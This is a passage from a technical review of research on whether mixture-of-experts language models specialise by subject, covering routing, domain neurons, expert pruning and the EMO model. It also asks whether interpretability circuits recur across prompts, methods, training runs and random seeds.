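Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, describe the effect mathematically by writing each token's vector as μ + ξ<sub>i</sub>, where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξ<sub>i</sub> is what distinguishes token i. They show that the balancing loss gets close to its minimum only if Pμ, the contribution of μ to the scores, is nearly the same for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax nor the top k, so μ then has little effect on routing. In a batch of mathematics, μ includes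 the information that marks the text as mathematics, which the router would need to route by subject.

The proof uses a simplified loss and assumes small scores. Real training also rewards good predictions, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect only part of the effect in practice. They suggest it may explain why Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that models balanced over small batches use the same experts for every topic. Wang and colleagues also found that the router in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, makes little use of the shared direction in deep layers. Trinity-Mini-Base, which uses another balancing method, doesn't show this pattern, but the two models were also trained with different optimisers, so the loss may not be the only cause.

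### Subjects, words or geometry

Early reports on mixture-of-experts models differed on what experts specialise in. The Mixtral report found little specialisation by subject. The OpenMoE report found that a token's identity largely determined which experts processed it, whatever the context. The OLMoE report found that text from different domains activated markedly different experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest reasons for the first two results. Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of one trained block, which would make them alike, and OpenMoE may not have trained for long enough. Wang and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b on the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but the overlap shrank in later layers, so context affects which experts those layers use.

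Their own account starts from the fact that the router is a linear map. For any two tokens,

‖Ph<sub>i</sub> − Ph<sub>j</sub>‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>‖

so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. They prove a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which the vectors vary most, and check it on five models. They conclude that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its representations, not from the routing architecture. They also call similar vectors both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their plots include tokens with very different vectors and similar scores, so similarity is sufficient and not necessary.

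This argument can't settle whether experts specialise by subject. A router that sent all mathematics to one expert and all French to another would obey the same inequality, provided the vectors for mathematics and French were far apart. Tests on real text give stronger evidence against subject experts. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their expert use overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than for entirely different questions. Prompts with different meanings used nearly identical experts while the model processed them, and expert use diverged only once the model began generating text. In deep layers, even prompts from unrelated domains could use the same experts, although the experts left out became important during generation. A study that records routing only on prompts could therefore miss specialisation that appears later.

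In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in three models a small group of experts, a "standing committee", receives most of the routing in every subject they tested. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this committee may process what all the texts share, such as sentence structure. If so, other experts could still specialise.

Routing is also more concentrated on some tasks than on others. *MoE-Spec* (2026) reports that in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, the eight most-used experts received more than 90 per cent of the routing probability on programming tasks, while it took 24 experts to reach 90 per cent on summarising news articles. These figures don't show whether other tasks use the same eight experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that experts do specialise on artificial data with clear clusters, but that ordinary text has no agreed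 division into clusters with which to compare the experts.

### What an expert does with its tokens

Routing shows which tokens reach an expert, but not what the expert does with them. Two experts could receive tokens from different languages and compute the same function, in which case swapping their weights would change nothing. An expert could also receive text on every subject and do one narrow job, such as closing brackets.

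In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) measured how specialised the experts in OLMoE were in their inputs and, separately, in their outputs. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters of related words, using from 10 to 5,000 clusters. They then compared the tokens each expert received with the average for its layer, and did the same for the words its output made more likely. Output specialisation rose sharply in the late layers and was highest with 5,000 clusters. They conclude that experts do narrow tasks rather than cover whole subjects.

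Some of that rise is nearly automatic, because dividing words into finer groups can reveal new differences between two distributions but rarely removes existing ones. The rise is still informative, because an expert that promoted all biology words in their usual proportions would score about the same with 10 clusters as with 5,000.

Herbst and colleagues also asked a language model to describe hundreds of experts. For each expert, the model received the 20 passages in which the expert's weighted output was largest, and the words that the output promoted. A second language model used the description to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts in the same layer. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One expert in OLMoE's layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Others complete chemical suffixes or continue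 patent documents. But a description based on an expert's strongest responses may leave out most of what the expert usually does.

In a further test, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the chosen expert should respond to "the" and promote "room". In most cases the chosen expert was among the eight largest direct contributors to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, 80 per cent of the time the router didn't select it at all. Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they didn't remove anything, and other parts of the model could replace an expert's direct contribution even if it is large. They recommend ablation as a further check.

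They also argue that single neurons are easier to interpret inside experts than in ordinary feed-forward blocks. They tested 58 concepts in 12 models, using classifiers that could read only a few neurons. One neuron was often nearly enough in a mixture-of-experts model, whereas ordinary models usually needed several. However, they kept the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so it had many more chances to produce a good classifier than an ordinary model with a few dozen layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it had received, so the router had already done part of the sorting.

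### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, propose that subject specialisation exists but doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. They scored each neuron i in expert e on a set of texts by

I = ‖w<sub>i</sub>‖ · √( Σ<sub>t</sub> (p<sub>t</sub> a<sub>t</sub>)<sup>2</sup> )

where a<sub>t</sub> is the neuron's activation on token t, p<sub>t</sub> is the weight the router gives the expert (zero if it isn't chosen), and ‖w<sub>i</sub>‖ is the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. Suppose the activation is 2, the routing weight 0.5 and the length 3. The neuron then adds a vector of length 3 to the layer's output on each token, and its score over 100 tokens is 3 × √100, or 30. The score measures the size of a neuron's contribution, not whether the contribution helps the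 model answer correctly.

They applied it to six models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only ordinary text. They ranked the neurons separately on two sets of 64 documents from each group.

| Neurons kept per layer | Shared by two samples from one group | Shared by two different groups | Expected by chance |
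|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51–68% | 8–13% | 1% |
| 6.25% | 58–74% | 15–24% | 6.25% |

The groups of neurons depend on the format of the text as well as its subject. On average, the groups found with ordinary text and with multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35 per cent of their neurons, while those found with two samples in the same format shared over 60 per cent. Some of the neurons that appear to be medical neurons are therefore specific to medical questions in one format. When Zhou and colleagues compared only texts in the same format, the neurons still differed clearly between subjects.

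Vocabulary explains some of the sharing. Restricting the analysis to the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every group raised the overlap between groups, in OLMoE from 24 to 48 per cent. But 74 to 91 per cent of the original gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained. The models therefore use different neurons for the same word in a mathematical text and a medical one, which a routing rule based only on words wouldn't produce.

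The neurons for a group are concentrated in certain experts. At the 6.25 per cent cut-off, the top tenth of experts held between 42 and 74 per cent of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two samples from one group shared 66 per cent of their neurons. If the samples had matched only in the number of neurons from each expert, with the neurons themselves chosen at random, they would have shared 38 per cent. So the samples match both in the experts and in the neurons inside them.

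To see whether each group has its own experts, Zhou and colleagues took the neurons selected for only one group. They called an expert enriched for a group if that group's share of these neurons was significantly higher in the expert than in the layer as a whole. For example, if code accounts for 10 per cent of these neurons in a layer but 30 per cent of those in one expert, that expert is enriched threefold for code.

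In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a typical group make up 16 per cent of all experts and hold 83 per cent of that group's exclusive neurons. They process 40 per cent of the group's tokens, counting a token once for each expert that processes it. They also process 14 per cent of the tokens from other groups, only slightly less than the 16 per cent expected from their number. Routing is much less selective in the older Qwen1.5 model, where the enriched experts process 27 per cent of their own group's tokens and 23 per cent of the tokens from other groups.

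This would explain how the earlier reports could disagree, since a study of whole experts finds that each receives a mix of tokens, even though the neurons inside are more specialised. The link between neurons and routing is partly a product of the measure, because a neuron's score rises when the router sends its expert more tokens. When Zhou and colleagues removed this effect by scoring neurons per token received, a modest association remained, with the typical correlation between an expert's enrichment for a group and the router's preference for that group falling from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38.

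### Are the domain neurons necessary, or specific?

Zhou and colleagues then set the top 10 per cent of neurons for one group to zero and tested each model on matching tasks. Without the code neurons, all six models scored at most 0.4 per cent on two programming tests. Without either set of mathematics neurons, they scored at most 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which some had previously scored above 90 per cent. Removing the same number of random neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

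The models clearly need these neurons. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test the models without code neurons on medicine or Chinese, so the experiment doesn't show that removing these neurons harms programming specifically. A model that could no longer write coherent text would fail at programming as completely as one that had lost only the ability to program. The researchers also left neurons in a set if other groups used them too.

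Question format again complicates the results. In Qwen3.5, removing the neurons for ordinary Chinese text lowered the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, only from 84 to 77 per cent, while removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37. Removing the neurons for medical questions raised Qwen1.5's score on a medical test from 15 to 46 per cent, but only because it changed how the model guessed. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the ablated one mostly answered "yes" or "no".

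### When the organisation forms

Zhou and colleagues also followed the scores through training in OLMoE and OpenMoE. Between consecutive saved versions, the typical rank correlation for single neurons was 0.94 in OLMoE and 0.84 in OpenMoE. When they summed the scores within each expert and ranked the experts, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.92. From the first saved version to the last, the correlations for neurons were only 0.34 and 0.45.

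Experts therefore look more stable than the neurons inside them. This is partly expected, because summing over a thousand neurons evens out their random changes. But the largest changes in OLMoE went in the same direction on new text 89 per cent of the time, which random changes wouldn't do. Neurons also changed rank when the routing hardly changed. After the main training, the first round of fine-tuning changed the ranking further, and later rounds barely changed it.

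### Pruning a model for one subject

Companies and researchers prune experts to save memory. They usually run sample text through a model, rank the experts by how much they contribute and delete the lowest-ranked. If experts did not specialise by subject, the choice of sample text would make little difference.

*AIMER* (2026) compares the results of pruning ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, with different sample texts. Every run used REAP, a pruning method that removes whole experts, and only the sample text changed.

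| Experts removed | Sample text | Code | Open-ended requests | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Web pages | 0.126 | 0.405 | 0.685 |
| 25% | Code | 0.534 | 0.352 | 0.665 |
| 25% | Equal mixture | 0.520 | 0.410 | 0.692 |
| 50% | Web pages | 0.012 | 0.199 | 0.592 |
| 50% | Code | 0.457 | 0.204 | 0.577 |
| 50% | Equal mixture | 0.434 | 0.218 | 0.586 |

Removing the quarter of experts that contribute least to web pages, rather than the quarter that contribute least to code, lowers the code score by three quarters, while the other two scores rise slightly. Code therefore seems to need many experts that other tasks can do without, which is causal evidence of some specificity. The opposite effect is weak. The experts kept when ranking on code do almost as well on multiple-choice questions, so the other tasks don't seem to depend on a separate group of experts that code can spare.

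Lists of experts can be harder to interpret than scores. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) pruned Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 experts per layer, and compared the 384 experts per layer chosen on code with the 384 chosen on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of grid puzzles. The lists shared an average of 287 experts per layer, almost the same as the 288 (384 × 384 / 512) expected from two random lists. This could be because code and puzzles use unrelated experts, or because the two lists came from different ranking rules.

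Within one subject, the choice of sample matters less. *Ban&Pick* (2025) reports that the experts it identified as important on one set of mathematics problems also worked for other sets. However, few experts are completely unused. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, each of the 10,240 experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B received some tokens from the sample text.

If subject neurons are scattered through mixed experts, pruning neurons should work better than pruning experts. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by their scores over 11 subjects and removed the lowest. With 75 per cent of neurons left, the better of their two ranking rules preserved between 94 and 98 per cent of performance on average. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the neuron method averaged 71.9 over 11 tests, compared with 69.0 for REAP, which prunes experts, and 74.7 for the intact model. But REAP did better when they removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B,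 scoring 60.8 against 52.7, so pruning neurons is not always better.

### EMO: training groups of experts to work alone

All these studies examined models designed for efficiency. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead trained a model, EMO, so that a small group of its experts could handle one subject by itself. Rather than use subject labels, they assumed that the words in one document usually belong to one subject, and restricted each document to a limited pool of experts.

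The router first computes its probabilities for every token in the document and averages them. The d experts with the highest averages form the pool:

D = top d of (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>

where T is the number of tokens. Every token then chooses its k experts from the pool, using its own probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Suppose there are four experts, k is 1, d is 2, and a document has two tokens:

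| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second token | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The pool contains experts 1 and 2, so the second token goes to expert 2 instead of expert 4. Over many documents, this encourages experts that suit the same documents to learn to work together. Two documents about medicine need not use the same pool, so any grouping by subject has to emerge in training.

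Wang, Bhagia and Min balanced the load across experts over much larger batches, because balancing over a few documents would spread each document's tokens across many experts, which conflicts with restricting the document to a pool. They also drew the pool size d at random for each document, because a model trained with pools of one size did worse with groups of other sizes.

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and eight work on any token. Wang, Bhagia and Min also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Only the training objective differed, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than one between models from different companies. With all experts available, the two scored as follows:

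| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO performs close to the standard model, but it scores lower on four of the five tests, and its mathematics score is about a seventh lower. The restriction therefore seems to reduce performance slightly, although Wang, Bhagia and Min say that EMO matches the standard model.

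### Running EMO on a fraction of its experts

To build a group for a subject such as physics, the researchers ran a few example questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability and kept the highest-ranked ones. They then ran the model with only those experts. Keeping 25 per cent of experts lowered EMO's score on the exam questions by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5 per cent lowered it by about 3. The standard model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points respectively. A 15-point drop would leave its MMLU score at about 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

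Random groups of EMO experts soon fell to the level of guessing, so the choice of experts matters. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model somewhat, but its scores still fell steeply. In a shorter training run, a group of 32 EMO experts matched or beat a 32-expert model trained from scratch. The exception was a miscellaneous category, whose questions share no subject. There, small EMO groups did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. One would expect this if each group holds only some of the model's abilities.

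The standard model and EMO also routed tokens differently. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens that used similar experts, the groups in the standard model matched types of word, such as prepositions and definite articles, while those in EMO matched subjects, such as health, United States politics and film reviews. The pools make tokens from the same document likely to end up in the same group, but they don't make this likely for different documents on the same subject.

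Much of the effect appears even when pools are introduced late in training. Wang, Bhagia and Min took the standard model after it had been trained on a trillion tokens and trained it with pools for a final 50 billion. The table gives MMLU scores.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Standard model, pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
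| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, the model trained with pools only in the last twentieth of training lost 3.5 points, while the model given only standard training lost about 10. Late training with pools therefore provided most of the benefit at that size, though less at smaller sizes.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also retrained a group of 32 experts separately from the rest of the model, then used them to replace the originals in the full model. The full model improved but didn't do as well as the retrained group alone, possibly because its router still sent some tokens to experts outside the group. They call this a preliminary test and give no figures. The result suggests that experts can be changed separately and still work with the rest of the model, but the replacement might have made the model worse at other subjects.

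### Does removing a subject's experts remove the ability?

Wang, Bhagia and Min propose that developers could switch off groups of experts, such as those for gambling or adult content in a children's product, or those for biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. They didn't test this. Their experiments show that a group is nearly sufficient for its subject, but not that it is necessary. With a physics group switched off, the model might still answer many physics questions using the other 96 experts.

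EMO's training may even make removing experts less effective. It trains the router to work with expert pools of many sizes, so the model may still perform fairly well on a subject when the best experts for it are missing. A direct test would delete the physics group, measure performance on physics and every other subject, and repeat this for each group. It would also need to retrain the remaining experts briefly on physics, because the deletion would give little protection against misuse if the ability returned after a few examples.

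For ordinary mixture-of-experts models, the ERNIE comparison is the closest to such a test, but it covers only code. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick note that DeepSeek's developers have used sensitivity to the removal of top experts as a sign of specialisation. But greater overall sensitivity shows that the experts are less redundant, not that each serves a separate subject.

### Assigning subjects in advance

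Designers can also decide beforehand what each expert should learn. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sukhbaatar and colleagues made several copies of one language model and trained each on a different domain, such as mathematics or code. They then placed the copies' feed-forward blocks in one model as experts, averaged the other weights, and trained the combined model further so that a router could learn to choose among the experts. Each expert starts with a known speciality, but the joint training can blur it.

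*FlexOlmo* (2025), by Shi and colleagues, trains experts separately. Organisations that don't want to share their data each train an expert alongside a fixed public model, and the finished experts are combined without further training. An organisation can later withdraw its expert, which also removes the influence of its private data, because that data never changed anyone else's expert. Ablating an expert in a jointly trained model can't guarantee this. Withdrawing an expert doesn't necessarily remove an ability, however. If the public model learned some medicine from public text, it will keep that knowledge after a hospital withdraws its expert.

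Wang, Bhagia and Min object that both designs depend on human categories. Subject labels are often ambiguous and hard to obtain for large amounts of text, and a fixed set of subjects can make the model difficult to use for a new one. They argue that this also limits overall performance. But fixed categories make it clear in advance which expert should matter for which test, whereas with EMO someone has to find the right experts for each subject.

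*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), by AlKhamissi and colleagues, divides each layer of a pretrained language model into four experts based on categories from neuroscience: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A training curriculum gives each expert its role. Removing an expert significantly impaired performance on tests from its own domain. EMO lacks this ablation. Because the training assigned the roles, the result shows that designers can build experts with a degree of causal specificity, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

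## Do the same components appear again across data, training runs and models?

A researcher who reports a module has usually run one search, on one set of prompts, in one trained network. Repeating the search with different prompts or another trained network shows how much the result depended on those choices. The criterion for finding the same module again depends on whether the claim is about particular neurons or about how a network divides its work.

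### The same neurons or the same organisation

Within one network, a neuron, such as neuron 512 of layer 7, is the same whichever prompts a researcher uses. It usually stays recognisable through further training because training changes its weights in small steps. Researchers can therefore repeat a search and use the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the sets of neurons found.

Neurons in separately trained networks don't correspond by position, so researchers must either match them by their activity or effects, or compare how the networks are organised. Different parts can be organised in the same way. In an example from He and colleagues, mechanical and electronic cash registers can both add the units first and carry to the next column.

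| What "module" refers to | What has to recur |
|---|---|
| A part to monitor, edit or delete in one model | The same neurons in that model, on other prompts and after any later training |
| The mechanism behind a behaviour | The same component under other reasonable searches, with no equally good rival |
| A kind of part that networks of some type develop | The same organisation in separately trained networks |

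The four groups of tasks that Han and colleagues found in six language models are evidence for the last claim, but they don't show whether neurons match. In an early study of the same type, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) trained a network from scratch five times to guide a metal loop along a wire. They ablated ten groups of neurons in turn in each of the five networks, recorded how the steering changed on 24 images, and sorted the 50 results into six clusters. Every cluster contained groups from at least four of the networks.

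Lillian and colleagues concluded that each network had regions with the same roles. But the clusters were only loosely separated, with a silhouette score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect. If the 50 results were divided at random into six clusters, each cluster would also contain results from about 4.3 of the five networks on average, so finding several networks in each cluster doesn't by itself show that the six roles are real.

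### How many circuits explain one small network?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons, the network was small enough to try every circuit:

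1. List every part of the network that contains a path from an input to the output.
2. Delete everything else and run that part as a network of its own.
3. Keep it if it gets every answer right.
4. Working forward from the inputs, list the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the activations of each neuron in it.

In one network, 85 circuits passed the third step, with an average of 536 consistent readings each and 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested every match by intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

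The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less of the network spare.

These counts overstate the number of competing explanations. If a circuit works and four other connections are harmless in any combination, the procedure counts 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 perfect circuits, although they all contain the same mechanism. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they give incompatible accounts of the network's intermediate steps.

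One reply is to accept only circuits with no unnecessary parts, but a toy example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that this requirement can mean several things. Five parts feed an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Part v<sub>1</sub> carries the input x<sub>2</sub>, parts v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub> both carry x<sub>1</sub>, and parts v<sub>4</sub> and v<sub>5</sub> both carry x<sub>1</sub> XOR x<sub>2</sub>. The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x<sub>2</sub>.

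| Circuit | Output | Can anything go? |
|---|---|---|
| v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>3</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | No single part, but v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub> can go together |
| v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | No |
| v<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | No |

In five circuits, no neuron or group of neurons can be removed without breaking the circuit: v<sub>1</sub> alone, and the four pairs that join v<sub>2</sub> or v<sub>3</sub> to v<sub>4</sub> or v<sub>5</sub>. Choosing the smallest leaves only v<sub>1</sub>, but that rule is a convention, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. In their networks, choosing the sparsest circuit still didn't narrow the choice to one.

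A better reply is to require an explanation to predict what happens when a component fails, as well as to reproduce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers two parallel pathways that can each do the job alone. A circuit with either pathway reproduces the behaviour, but predictions about failure can show which explanation is right. If A1 alone were the addition circuit in the earlier toy network with two adders, ablating it would ruin addition, but addition still works. The same test rules out A2 alone, which leaves the explanation that includes both.

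Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough without being unique if it lets someone predict or control the network. That is enough for an engineer who wants any set of neurons that changes an answer, but not for someone who calls those neurons *the* module for the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists inferring uniqueness from existence among common errors.

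### Rival sets of neurons in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his enemy, Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as Simba. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

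Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. A researcher who had found only one of those subsets might have called it the module for that step. Such pairs were more common when the model had lower confidence in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

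Part of the effect was disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. The groups also worked on rephrasings of the same question but much less well on other questions, so they aren't general modules for two-step reasoning.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can be stable across questions without doing anything specific. Zeroing 12 neurons in a small model cut its preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. The group had a similar effect on ten new questions, and the same neuron had the largest effect on every question. Yet replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied. The model depended on a nearly constant signal, and there was no sign that the neurons carried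 information about any particular city.

Strict criteria sometimes single out one set of components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the indirect object task (IOI). They replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from a second prompt and counted how often the model's answer changed to match that prompt. When they required a success rate of 90 per cent, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient in each of five small language models.

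### How much circuits change with the prompts and the method

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They used exact interventions to measure the effects of single connections in GPT-2 small, and found that a typical connection's effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With attribution patching, a faster way to estimate these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

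They then repeated the whole search on changed data, in three models and on up to three tasks. When they drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with repeats allowed, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their connections. The index was 0.79 for newly generated data sets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing figure leaves out one task, subject–verb agreement, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other two.

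Changing the search method could matter more. Seven versions of the search in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave circuits of 10 to 33 connections for a task about which year comes later. Six of the circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, disagreeing with it on about a fifth of prompts, but one of these six had an index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. The variation on IOI doesn't show that there are several good explanations, because every circuit there failed to reproduce the full model's answers, disagreeing with it on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

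Méloux and colleagues also point out that an unstable search doesn't prove that an explanation is unidentifiable, since better estimates or more data might remove the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, removed some of this variation by changing how they score a connection. The usual method moves from one prompt to its counterpart in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies by the total change in activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then add the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the gradient is 2, then by 1 while the gradient is 0. Their method gives the true effect, 6, while the usual one multiplies the average gradient, 1, by the total change, 4, and gives 4. Their circuits were at least as stable as the older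 method's when they drew new samples.

Better scoring didn't remove the differences between sentence patterns. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to sentence pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups. This may be compatible with the high overlap under paraphrasing, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit and didn't paraphrase the agreement task. An average over both patterns can be stable even if no single sentence uses the resulting circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also warns that swapping in equivalent examples can change a circuit substantially, and proposes stability guarantees to address this.

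### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap between circuits doesn't show whether they work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and must produce D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixture, and searched for a circuit three times with each of these five sets. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits.

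The core is the set of connections found in all five conditions. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy rose when the connections found for only one band were added to the core.

| Model size | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on that band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
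| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections identified for rare words helped almost as much with common words. Circuits from repeated searches on the same frequency band performed equally well on one another's test data, although in the largest model only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections recurred in all three searches. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected two mechanisms.

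The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92 per cent on common words, whereas circuits from common words scored 72 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices in the analysis, also reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. To decide whether two circuits are the same mechanism, researchers therefore have to run each on the other's data.

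### Through training and across model sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) followed several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Different attention heads sometimes took over a job during training, but the overall algorithm remained, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes. This is good evidence that the models share an organisation and that a fixed list of heads is unreliable. The rankings of neurons and experts in mixture-of-experts models also shift during training.

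He, Wu and colleagues found a smaller change of the same kind. In one language model, the number of heads needed for IOI went from two to three and back during the second half of training. They required a 95 per cent success rate, so if the best pair's rate fell from 96 per cent at one checkpoint to 94 at the next, the count would rise to three even though the pair had barely changed.

Fine-tuning can leave a circuit largely in place. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash and colleagues, 2024) studied how a Llama model tracks which object is in which box. Mostly the same circuit did this before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned versions did it better. The result covers one ability in one family of models.

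### Across random seeds

A random seed sets a network's starting weights, and often the order of its training data. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the smallest set of neurons that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks that perform a task perfectly can therefore differ even in the size of a component. This difference alone doesn't show that they use different algorithms, because one network may spread the same quantity over more neurons than another.

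In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They measured each neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and compared it with that of every neuron in the other models. Only 1 to 5 per cent were universal, meaning that a neuron in another model consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation, and they fell into a few families. Some, for example, raised or lowered the model's certainty about the next token.

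The other neurons may still carry information that recurs. Suppose one network stores two independent quantities in separate neurons, while another mixes them as in the earlier two-neuron example. If the quantities have equal variance, each neuron in the first network has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with its best match in the second. If 100 quantities are mixed evenly over 100 neurons, this correlation falls to 0.1. Both networks contain the same information in the same number of dimensions, but a search for matching neurons would miss this shared information.

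Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find better units. These are small networks that learn a long list of features and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained several on the same layer of the same language model, changing only the autoencoder's random seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features appeared under different seeds. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

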